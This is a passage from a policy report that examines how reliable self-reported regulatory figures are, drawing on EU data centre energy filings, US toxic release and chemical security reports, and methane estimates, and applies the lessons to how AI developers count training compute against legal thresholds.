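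The team also divided each site's annual energy use by its installed power to find how many hours the site would have taken to use that energy at full load. It treated results above 8,760 hours, the length of a year, or below 50 hours as implausible, and flagged 183 sites. Another check found 80 entries with an unlikely ratio of power to floor area, some of them probably from the same sites. Overall, the team judged 76.8% of sites reliable and 151 potentially unreliable. Since 151 is fewer than the 183 that failed the full-load test, the team must not have required sites to pass every test to count as reliable.

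The published averages also look unreliable. The average filer had 17,075 kW of installed power, which together with the average energy use implies only about 1,160 hours at full load. The medians, 1,287 kW and 8.0 million kWh, imply about 6,200 hours. A few operators probably entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts. One 1,300 kW site entered in watts would raise the average across some 750 sites by about 1,700 kW. The Commission's software had no automated validation to catch such errors, whereas EPA's filing software for the TRI has built-in checks.

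Dutch data from the second round show a different problem. The Netherlands publishes its operators' reports, and Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and has operators as members, found in *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) that 27% of the Dutch sites gave neither total nor IT energy use. Those sites held 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the other sites. In Minnesota, by contrast, the facilities that failed to report to the TRI tended to be small. The Dutch sites had filed reports, so ignorance of the law cannot explain why they left out the most important figures. The first year's permission to omit energy figures had also expired. Some operators may have relied on a separate provision that lets them keep trade secrets out of what they publish.

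### The second and third rounds

Coverage rose in the Netherlands. The number of sites in the Dutch data went from 80 in the first round to 104 in the second, an increase of 30%. (The Commission's study counted 85 for the first.) Uptime Institute cites three estimates of how many data centres the country has:

| Source of the estimate | Dutch data centres | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
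| Dutch Data Center Association | 184 | 43% | 57% |
| Data Center Map | 194 | 41% | 54% |
| Cloudscene | 289 | 28% | 36% |

The choice among the three estimates changes the compliance rate more than a year of progress does, but the rate rises under all three unless the number of data centres grew as fast as the number reporting.

It is unclear whether coverage rose across the EU. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the second round as "compromised by concerns over confidentiality" and reports that the release of the 2024 figures renewed doubts about their quality. The third round was due in May 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. That round may be the first fair test of whether better instructions help, because the user manual and reporter guide on the European Commission's website date from September 2025, after the first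 two deadlines had passed.

### Why most sites did not file

Governments were late as well as companies. In *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, an analysis for Uptime Institute, Dietrich (2025) noted that 21 of the 27 countries had not passed the national legislation needed for reporting. Three had not appointed the official who controls access to the database, so operators there could not file. According to EUDCA's guide, the duty to report applied whether or not a country had written it into national law.

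The country figures limit how much of the gap these delays can explain. The six countries without usable reports had an estimated 173 data centres, 12% of the 1,429 that did not file. Italy, France, Spain, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden account for 59%, and at least some operators in each of them did file. National delays may still have reduced the number of reports in these seven countries. According to the Commission's study, Ireland struggled to set up its data collection. In response to criticism in the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, Ireland's energy department pointed out that no member state had supplied full information.

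Operators that report on time can also appear late if their government is late in passing on the data. Where a national system exists, operators file with their own authorities, which send the data to the European Commission. The study lists Germany and the Netherlands among the countries that failed to submit their data in time, yet both had above-average coverage in the end.

Dietrich inferred from the Dutch data that many companies running data centres for their own use had misread or been misinformed about their reporting duties, and thought that some may have believed the first deadline had moved to May 2025. Other operators did not know how to calculate the figures. Nobody had defined how to measure server capacity or specified whether floor area includes a roof with cooling equipment on it. Equinix, one of the largest companies renting out data centre space, sent its tenants instructions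 with two of the definitions wrong. At a workshop for the Commission's study, 75% of 71 respondents rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult.

These complaints explain blank and wrong entries better than they explain missing reports, at least in the first year. Operators who were unsure how to measure server capacity did not yet have to report it, and those who were unsure about the roof could still report a site's name and address.

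Colocation, where one company runs the building and its customers own the servers, caused a more persistent problem. The operator must file the report but may not know what its customers' equipment does, and contracts often forbid it from sharing what it does know. Colocation sites made up 54% of the filers, so this arrangement did not prevent filing altogether. Hinterholzer said the arrangement mainly affects data about the IT equipment, while operators can more easily get electricity and water figures for the building.

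### Penalties and the German law

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, passed in November 2023, applies to data centres of 300 kW or more and sets efficiency standards as well as reporting requirements. Dietrich counted six countries with national laws implementing the EU scheme, and only the German and Dutch laws had penalties for failing to comply. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, reviewed the first round of reporting in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* and was not aware of any consequences for operators that had not reported.

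The two countries with penalties had a combined coverage rate of 65%, compared with 23% in the other 25. Part of Germany's lead comes from how the study counted. Of the 335 German filers, 73 did not report more than 500 kW, and some of those had to file only because Germany's threshold is lower. Counting only the 262 that did, against the same 456 sites, gives 57%. The study elsewhere cites a directory with 529 German data centres, which would reduce the rate to 50%, still far above the rates in Spain, Italy and Ireland.

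The comparison does not isolate the effect of penalties. Germany's law came early and imposed duties beyond reporting, and either could have raised the number of reports. France reached 50% and Poland 41% without penalties, by Dietrich's count, while the Netherlands reached 44% with them. A national law backed by penalties probably helps, but two countries are too few to tell how much the penalties contributed.

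### Companies that refused

According to Dietrich, several large hyperscalers refused to report their data, either to the database or to the colocation operators whose buildings they used. They also told those operators not to report any building where they were the only tenant. Some hyperscalers and other clients rejected contract clauses that would have required them to supply the figures. One operator considered asking its tenants for data in a general letter and hoping that nobody would answer. Dietrich relied on conversations with operators and industry associations and named none of the hyperscalers, so it is unknown how many of the missing sites their refusal explains.

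Their stated concern was confidentiality, although the Commission's regulation of March 2024 already required the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this clause to nearly identical proposals from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reported that the Commission denied copying the text. People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if it published data on individual sites.

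However, about two thirds of the estimated sites did not report despite the confidentiality clause, perhaps partly because companies did not trust it. The Netherlands had passed a law to publish the reports and put the first round's forms online, and Dietrich found that operators feared other countries would follow. The Dutch results only partly support the Commission's fear. More sites filed in the round after publication, but many of the larger ones gave no energy figures, which a company worried about disclosure can leave out of its report.

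The promise of secrecy is also under political pressure. Euronews (2026) reported that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to delete the confidentiality clause. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the Commission proposed a rating scheme in September 2026 for individual data centres above 500 kW, with the first labels expected in 2027. A company that filed in 2024 expecting its figures to stay secret could reasonably wonder how long they would.

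### Which of these failures could recur with compute reports

The national delays arose because some 2,000 sites had to report under 27 governments. An AI developer above the European compute threshold notifies the Commission directly, so no national government has to pass a law or open a database first. It is also unclear how many data centres were required to report, mostly because there are so many of them. Only ten or twenty AI developers might be above the threshold, few enough to investigate one by one.

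The colocation problem also largely disappears, because the company that must report the figure also knows it. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider still plans the training run and can count the operations. The problem would return if a law made cloud providers report their customers' training runs. Like a colocation operator, the provider would then have a legal duty to supply information that belongs to a more powerful customer.

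Unclear definitions could trouble ten reporters as much as two thousand. Even Equinix, a large specialist company, misread how to measure server capacity. Companies could also refuse again over confidentiality, even if they understand the rules and have enough staff to comply. The AI Act gives them one less reason to refuse, since the notification goes to a single recipient and no member state can publish its own national file. But companies would still depend on a promise of secrecy that the EU could later change, and details of a training run may be more commercially sensitive than electricity use.

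The 1,429 sites that did not file are also a much smaller sample of corporate behaviour than their number suggests, because one hyperscaler's refusal to report may remove twenty buildings from the data. The non-filers that most resemble a frontier developer may be only a few companies.

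## Wrong figures in pollution reports

A company can file every report on time and still report wrong figures, for at least four reasons. Someone may make an honest mistake, as when a data centre operator enters watts in a box meant for kilowatts. The estimation method may be poor, so that it produces a wrong figure even when applied perfectly. The company may choose, from several permitted methods, the one whose result suits it. Or it may knowingly file a false figure.

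| Source | Has the reporter broken a rule? | Usual direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Often, without meaning to | Some too high, some too low |
| Poor estimation method | No | Whichever way the method leans |
| Favourable choice among methods | Usually not | Towards whatever benefits the reporter |
| Falsification | Yes | Towards whatever benefits the reporter |

The direction of the errors can suggest their cause but rarely proves it. If about as many companies report too much pollution as too little, most of the errors are probably honest. If nearly all of them report too little, the cause could be a method that tends to underestimate pollution, a series of convenient choices, or lies. Telling these apart takes evidence from inside the company about what it knew and which methods it considered.

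Falsification is the hardest of these to measure. According to a study of wastewater treatment plants, *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment* (Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues, 2017), American regulators have worried about fraud in self-reported environmental data and suggested that enforcement is unlikely to detect it. If the regulators are right, finding few proven cases would be poor evidence of honest reporting.

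### Emission factors and methane

Many pollution figures come from multiplying a facility's activity by an emission factor, the published average release per unit of that activity:

emissions = activity × emission factor

With a hypothetical published factor of 0.4 pounds of a pollutant per ton of metal, a smelter that makes 50,000 tons a year would report 20,000 pounds. The method is cheap because the smelter doesn't need an instrument in its smokestack. EPA (2020) lists area-wide emissions estimates among the uses of its factors, which it has published since 1972. The factors are averages, which suit an area better than a single plant because plants above the average offset those below it.

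Even the average can be badly wrong if a few sites release most of the pollution. Imagine 1,000 gas wells with equal output. At 990 of them, leaks amount to 10 tons a year. At the other ten, where something has broken, they amount to 1,000 tons each. The total is 19,900 tons, so the correct factor is 19.9 tons per well. To establish the factor, a research team picks 30 wells at random and measures them. The probability that all 30 are ordinary wells is

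0.99^30 ≈ 74%

In that case the team publishes a factor of 10 tons, half the true average. If its sample includes one broken well, the factor is 43 tons, more than twice the true average.

Even the correct factor would give every operator a wrong figure. Operators would report about twice what each ordinary well leaks and 2% of what each broken well leaks. The national total would be right, but nobody could use the reports to find the wells that need repair.

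Real oil and gas fields look much like this. The Los Angeles Times article *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024) covered a study in *Nature* led by the energy analyst Evan Sherwin. Sherwin's team combined about a million aerial measurements of individual sites from 15 survey campaigns, covering six regions that produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. The team used simulations to estimate leaks too small to measure from the air.

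Estimated losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one region to 9.63% in another, so a single national rate would be far off in at least one of those regions. Overall emissions were about three times the government's estimate. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times that in most cases, roughly 1% of sites cause about half of the emissions.

The study reveals much more about the official method than about the companies that use it, because it tested the government's estimate for the whole industry and did not examine the forms that individual operators had filed. An operator who multiplied its activity by the official factor followed the rules, even if a broken valve was releasing a hundred times the average. Some operators may have known about such leaks when they filed the average, but measurements from an aircraft can't show that. The industry had little reason to ask for better factors,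 since the official estimate put its emissions at about a third of their true level.

### Other permitted methods, and the choice among them

A facility can work out its emissions without emission factors, by subtraction or by measurement, but both methods can also be badly wrong. In the subtraction method, called mass balance, a factory subtracts the amount of a chemical that went into products and waste from the amount it handled, and counts the rest as emissions. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey, led by co-author Masahiro Oguchi, of how reliable the figures in Japan's pollution register are. The survey found that mass balance results could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

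Even careful staff may report a very wrong emissions figure because of a small measurement error. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 tons of solvent, of which 990 tons end up in products and waste and 10 tons evaporate. The factory calculates evaporation by subtracting the amount in products and waste from the amount it bought. If it measures the 990 tons 1% too high, it gets 999.9 tons and reports that 0.1 tons evaporated. If it measures 1% too low, it reports 19.9 tons.

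The survey also judged about half of the data from direct monitoring unreliable because factories did not monitor often enough. A factory that samples its smokestack twice a year will probably miss the worst days, which is the same problem the research team had when it sampled 30 wells. Between 30% and 40% of all the data were questionable because factories had used outdated or unsuitable emission factors.

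Some of those factories presumably made an honest error because they did not know that a newer factor existed. Others may have kept the old factor because it gave a lower figure. The old factor gives the same result in either case, so readers cannot tell from the figure alone why a factory used it.

The Sierra Club (2023), an environmental campaign group, looked at this kind of leeway in American heavy industry. Its database covers 215 facilities that were operating in 2020, most of them making iron, steel or cement. The group considers the accuracy of their public greenhouse gas and toxic emissions data uncertain, largely because the facilities have freedom in how they report to EPA. That freedom gives companies an opportunity to report in ways that make them look better, but does not establish that they did so.

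An analyst could use the method codes on the TRI's Form R to check whether facilities tend to change methods in years when the change lowers their reported releases. This would be only a partial test, because the codes do not include the figures that other methods would have produced, and a company that has used the method with the lowest figures from the beginning never needs to switch.

### Comparing the reports with the air

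Social scientists have seldom checked self-reported figures against other data, according to *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, a book chapter that uses toxic releases as one of its examples. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) did so in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*. They compared the air emissions that plants reported to the TRI with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA's pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

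The mismatch has innocent explanations as well as suspicious ones. A monitor measures whatever is in the air around it, including pollution from traffic and from workshops too small to have to report. Peng and colleagues note that most emissions of the solvents xylene, toluene and ethylbenzene in Tokyo came from sources below the reporting threshold. A factory there could halve its releases without much effect on the nearest monitor's readings.

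The second test in the 2006 study did not depend on matching plants to monitors. It used Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many large collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

This gives 30.1% for the digit 1 and 4.6% for the digit 9. A release of 100 pounds has to double before its first digit changes to 2, while a release of 900 pounds needs to grow by only 11% to reach 1,000 and start with a 1 again. Quantities that range from a few pounds to millions therefore tend to begin with low digits. Guessed or invented numbers often don't follow this pattern.

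De Marchi and Hamilton checked that the monitors' measurements had more low first digits than high ones, then looked for the expected pattern in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot show how large the errors were, whether the reports were too high or too low, or whether managers guessed or lied.

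A later study reached a much more favourable verdict on the TRI. Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, examined the total releases of 7,684 facilities in areas with a history of flood disasters:

| First digit | Benford's law | Share of facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.4% |
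| 4 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 4.3% |

The fit is close, which Osiecki and colleagues took as a sign that the data contain no widespread errors or manipulation. The test doesn't support a conclusion that broad. If every facility in the country reported exactly half of its releases, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because the law holds whatever unit the numbers are in. An emission factor that is too low by the same proportion for everyone would also pass.

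The study's second digits also seem to fit the expected distribution less closely. Zero should be the second digit in 12.0% of cases but was in 14.5%, or about 190 more facilities than expected. Rounding is the obvious explanation, since a manager with a rough estimate is more likely to write 2,000 than 2,130. Rounding is harmless, but it suggests that many of these figures are rough estimates.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Adding up a facility's figures for all chemicals can hide a problem with the figures for one of them, such as lead. Reporting may also have improved over time. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to lead again and found better figures than before, which they call a puzzle in their subtitle.

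Reported figures can be checked more directly against physical limits, because some are too low to be believable. Peng and colleagues divided the mercury that American coal power plants reported to the TRI by the heat from the fuel they burned. According to the literature, plants with advanced controls emit at least 3 × 10^-8 pounds of mercury per million British thermal units, about a hundredth of the lowest rate in EPA's older emission factors. After 2009, some plants' reports implied rates below that minimum.

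Peng and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They had to match the two databases by location, and pairing a plant with a larger neighbour would make its rate look too low. Several other flaws they identify would raise the rates, so those flaws cannot explain the implausibly low values. They conclude that plants may have underestimated their mercury because of weak methods, reporting problems, or both.

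### A distance that helped decide which rules applied

An error in a TRI release figure usually doesn't change a facility's reporting duties, which depend on how much of a chemical it handles. A law on chemical plant security is a closer match to AI compute thresholds, because each plant calculated a number that helped determine what else the law required of it.

Under rules dating from 2007, American facilities that held at least a set amount of any of 322 hazardous chemicals had to fill in an online form for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was looking for sites that terrorists might attack. If a chemical could form a toxic cloud, the facility had to report its "Distance of Concern", the radius within which brief exposure could cause serious injury or death. DHS used the distance to estimate how many people an attack would kill. It used that estimate and other information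 to decide whether the facility was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers it belonged to.

High-risk plants had to assess their vulnerabilities, get a security plan approved and undergo inspections. They faced penalties of up to $25,000 a day for defying an order. Other plants generally had no further duties under the programme. About 37,000 facilities filed the form, and DHS classed about 2,900 as high-risk.

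The distance was not hard to calculate. The facility entered the chemical, the quantity and the type of terrain into an online calculator that EPA had developed. To find out how many got it right, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) took a random sample of 475 facilities, identified 91 with enough of a chemical that could form a toxic cloud, and repeated their calculations. Scaled up to all facilities, the results were:

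| | Central estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities with a toxic release threat | 7,749 | 6,409 to 9,092 |
| Those that misreported the distance | 4,173 | 2,798 to 5,822 |
| Those that reported too short a distance | 2,384 | 1,213 to 4,129 |

GAO's headline finding was that more than 2,700 of 6,400 facilities, or 44%, had misreported. Both figures are the low ends of their intervals. The central estimates give a misreporting rate of 54%, or about 49 of the 91 facilities in the sample. About 28 of those 49 reported distances that were too short, and the other 21 presumably reported distances that were too long.

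Some of the errors were large. One facility with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia reported a distance of 0.9 miles, when the shortest distance that could have been correct was 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the correct zone was at least seven times as large as the reported one. The estimate of how many people an attack could kill therefore left out everyone living in the rest of the correct zone.

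DHS officials told GAO that they did not verify the distances because they believed most facilities knew the calculator from EPA's accident rules. That familiarity may have caused some of the errors. EPA's rules let a facility account for walls, drains and other structures that would contain a spill, but DHS told facilities to leave these out because its concern was a deliberate release. A facility that copied its EPA figure could therefore have reported too short a distance to DHS.

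Confusion between the two sets of rules cannot explain the distances that were too long. Reporting too long a distance also brought a facility no benefit and could have subjected it to stricter duties. So honest mistakes probably account for a large share of the errors, although some of the distances that were too short may have been deliberate.

Wrong distances seem to have put few facilities in the wrong category. DHS recalculated the results for GAO's sample and found one high-risk facility that might be misclassified. That corresponds to about 85 nationally, with a confidence interval from 2 to 543. GAO could not confirm the result because it had no access to the DHS software. DHS said it also considered other factors, so an error in the distance did not necessarily change a facility's risk category. By contrast, a miscount alone can put a developer on the wrong side of a compute threshold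 if its model is close to it.

DHS verified forms only from facilities it had already classed as high-risk, so nobody would look for an error that had kept a facility out of that group. California's AI law has a similar gap for developers that miscount their compute and conclude they are below the threshold.

The errors at the chemical plants were easy to correct. DHS already had each facility's chemicals, quantities and terrain in its database, and GAO used those data to repeat the calculations. DHS planned a new form that would calculate the distance automatically. By 2018 it had introduced a review to check facilities' self-reported information, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). A government that receives only a total number of training operations, without the figures used to calculate it, cannot repeat the calculation.

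The 54% rate itself is a poor forecast for AI developers. The chemical programme could cover food factories, warehouses and universities, many of which probably had no specialist to read the DHS instructions. But these facilities had an official calculator and only a few inputs to enter. Counting training compute involves more decisions, and a frontier developer's technical skill does not help if the rules leave some of those decisions open.

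### Cuts on paper and cuts in pollution

Misreporting can distort a trend as well as a single figure. In the early 2000s, the EPA announced that toxic releases had fallen by about 54.5% since 1988. That percentage comes from what facilities reported, so it includes any change in how they estimated releases. Such a change can produce a "paper reduction", in which reported pollution falls but actual pollution does not.

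Suppose a smelter's releases never change, but in its fifth year of reporting it replaces an emission factor that gives 100 tons with one that gives 60. The register then shows a 40% cut. The new figure may well be more accurate, but the trend will be false unless someone also recalculates the first four years. Peng and colleagues point out that in Japan, earlier estimates are not always revised when the methods change.

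*Toxic Releases and Risk Disparity* attributes many of the reductions that American facilities reported in the early 1990s to changes in paperwork. It also warns that changes to the chemical list and reporting thresholds can hide the true trend. The researchers studied only hazardous air pollutants, partly because these had stayed on the list, and started from 1989 because they distrusted the first year's figures.

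Some of the decline was nevertheless real. In *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments* (2007), EPA's Office of Inspector General examined the National Emissions Inventory, a separate federal database of air pollution. The auditors found its reliability uncertain and noted that changes in estimation methods had affected the reported emissions. They still considered it reasonable to conclude that emissions of toxic air pollutants had decreased. Air monitors, which do not rely on estimates, also indicated a general reduction.

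The same auditors objected when EPA planned to use the inventory to judge the remaining health risk near particular kinds of plants. The reliability of figures for individual sites varied considerably, so EPA could have regulated some industries too strictly and others too leniently. Such data may be good enough to show a national decline but useless for deciding what one plant has to do.

Defenders of pollution registers can reply that flawed figures still led companies to pollute less. A state official looking for a county's largest polluters needs only a rough ranking, and a manager who has to estimate a plant's losses for the first time may discover that it is wasting expensive chemicals. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, partly supports this reply. It suggests that if TRI reporting did lead refineries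 to clean up, this was most probably because state and local governments used the data.

But the refinery study also argues that people have overestimated the TRI's effect and underestimated the effect of ordinary regulations on other, non-toxic pollutants. The Inspector General's auditors likewise attributed part of the fall in toxic air pollution to emission standards that EPA set under a 1990 law. Companies had more than one reason to cut pollution, and the TRI's figures cannot show how much each reason contributed.

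The defence also applies less well to compute reporting, because a rough figure can identify a county's worst polluters but cannot show whether a model is above or below a threshold when its count is close to it.

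## How training compute is counted and where the count can err

A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the model's design or from the time the chips spent working. Both methods use the developer's own records, so a careful engineer can estimate the total closely for any one run. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder.

### Counting from the model

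A language model consists mainly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes the tokens and predicts what comes next, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. It has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter, and also how it depends on the values that each layer of the model received from the layer before. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is therefore two operations forward and four backward for every parameter and token:

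training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, along with calculations for eight small models that it does not name. One has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another developer had only 61 billion tokens of data but trained its model on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An outsider who knew the size of the dataset but assumed a single pass would get a figure 164 times too low.

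Using the wrong number of parameters can also make the count wrong. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models the formula should include only the active parameters. If a model has eight times as many parameters in total as it uses on each token, using the total makes the compute estimate eight times too high.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier tokens in the same passage. In a standard design, this work adds roughly the following fraction to the count:

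passage length in tokens ÷ (12 × width)

Width means how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. For a model with a width of 16,000, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 4% to the count, and passages of 200,000 tokens more than double it. Developers usually train on very long passages for only a small part of a run, which limits the error. The Commission's footnote on when the formula is safe compares the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width, apparently by mistake. Practically every language model would pass that test.

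### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer says a chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. For one of its eight models, the Commission multiplies 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the result would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

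A chip's peak speed, in operations per second, is higher when each number takes up fewer bits. Halving the bits often about doubles the speed. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same however many bits its numbers use. Two developers could therefore run identical chips for the same time and correctly report counts that differ by a factor of two.

The chips may also do work that does not belong in the count. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The guidelines let providers leave this recomputation out. An engineer who measures utilisation by how busy the chips were has to subtract it, or the compute count will be up to a third too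 high.

### The European rules

The Commission released the final guidelines on 18 July 2025 after changing several points in its consultation draft, according to a comparison of the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025) by the international law firm Orrick. Providers may use either method. In their best judgement, their estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. It allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

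The margin matters most near a threshold. A developer that reports 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the European threshold, could be within the permitted error even if the true figure is 1.28 × 10^25. Read literally, the wording would even let a developer whose best estimate is 1.25 × 10^25 report 0.97 × 10^25, since the true figure would be within 30% of the reported one, though the Commission presumably did not intend this.

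As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods change so quickly, but it gives examples:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model |
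| Generating synthetic data (text or other data produced by a model) that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers |
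| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them |
| | Recomputation to save memory |

Small differences in how a developer builds a model can make a large difference to the count. Suppose a company has an old model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it continues training that model with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the new version's count is 1.1 × 10^26. If it instead uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model on the old one's answers, the count is 2 × 10^25 plus the compute used to generate the answers.

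The documentation requirement could be the most useful of these rules, because a regulator with the chip count, hours and utilisation can repeat a developer's calculation, as GAO did for the chemical plants.

### One model, several totals

An invented model shows how much depends on the inclusion rule. It has 4 × 10^11 active parameters, and its developer trains it on 3 × 10^13 tokens. This first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is called pretraining:

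6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method gives the same result if the developer ran 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 6 million seconds (69 days).

The developer then used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and the training software reinforced whatever worked. It also used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to generate synthetic data, and kept one sample in ten.

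| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the synthetic data it kept | 9.35 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus all the synthetic data it generated | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |

The arithmetic in all of these rows is correct. Under the Commission's rules, the total is 1.07 × 10^26, or 9.2 × 10^25 if the developer has made its synthetic data public. Both figures are far above the European threshold, so in Europe the choice affects only what the developer reports.

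In California, the choice could decide whether the company is a frontier developer. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. A company lawyer could defend a total of 9.2 × 10^25 and a state lawyer could defend 1.07 × 10^26. The disagreement might never come up, because the company does not have to send the state its count.

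### The dispute over what to include

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out its own counting rules in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. Like the later European guidelines, the brief counts every operation equally and excludes recomputation. The Forum reasons that recomputation only replaces information the developer could have kept in memory and does not make the model more capable. It would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It would also have developers report only the best variant of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and reveal little.

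Developers often try several versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum's most contested rule would leave out the compute spent on these discarded branches, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model".

Critics who published rival accounting principles in 2025 argue that the Forum's rules would create loopholes that let developers strategically omit substantial parts of their development work. They object to excluding recomputation and discarded branches, to letting developers choose a calculation method according to context, and to counting separately trained models together only if the developer has also trained them jointly. They want developers to file itemised accounts, but would allow reasonable estimates and leave out the compute used to create existing open resources.

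The Forum has the better argument on recomputation. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models, and the one whose chips had less memory would report up to a third more compute. The itemised accounts that the critics demand would still be useful, since a regulator could see how much a developer had subtracted and ask about an implausible amount.

The Forum's case on discarded branches is weaker. Suppose a developer trains ten branches with 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best. The other nine contributed nothing directly to its parameters, but the developer needed them to identify the best one. The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the ten. Yet the Commission excludes compute that improves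 a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This distinction is becoming harder to apply as developers hand more of their research to AI systems. If an AI agent runs the ten branches and selects the best, it is unclear whether the exclusion applies, because humans may not have learnt anything from the other nine.

Counting all the compute used in development would also cause problems. Denain and Wu, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that the final training run comes after experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and work on models that the company never releases, so developing a model takes much more compute than the final run alone. A threshold that legislators chose with final runs in mind would cover many more models if all of this counted. Developers would also have to decide how to divide an experiment's compute among the models it informed.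 And if safety tests counted, a company just below the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) takes a third position, that only pretraining compute should count. Pretraining compute fits the scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, and a developer would not have to recount after every round of fine-tuning. This rule is also by far the easiest to check. In the invented example, the count stays at 7.2 × 10^25 whatever the developer does after pretraining.

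Reinforcement learning has since made that rule less attractive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Counting only pretraining compute would probably have missed most of the difference between them.

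Adding the stages together is also an incomplete solution. Epoch AI argues that if an operation of post-training continues to add more capability than an operation of pretraining, the sum will become a steadily worse guide to what a model can do. In the invented example, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning might add more to the model's capability than the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP before it.

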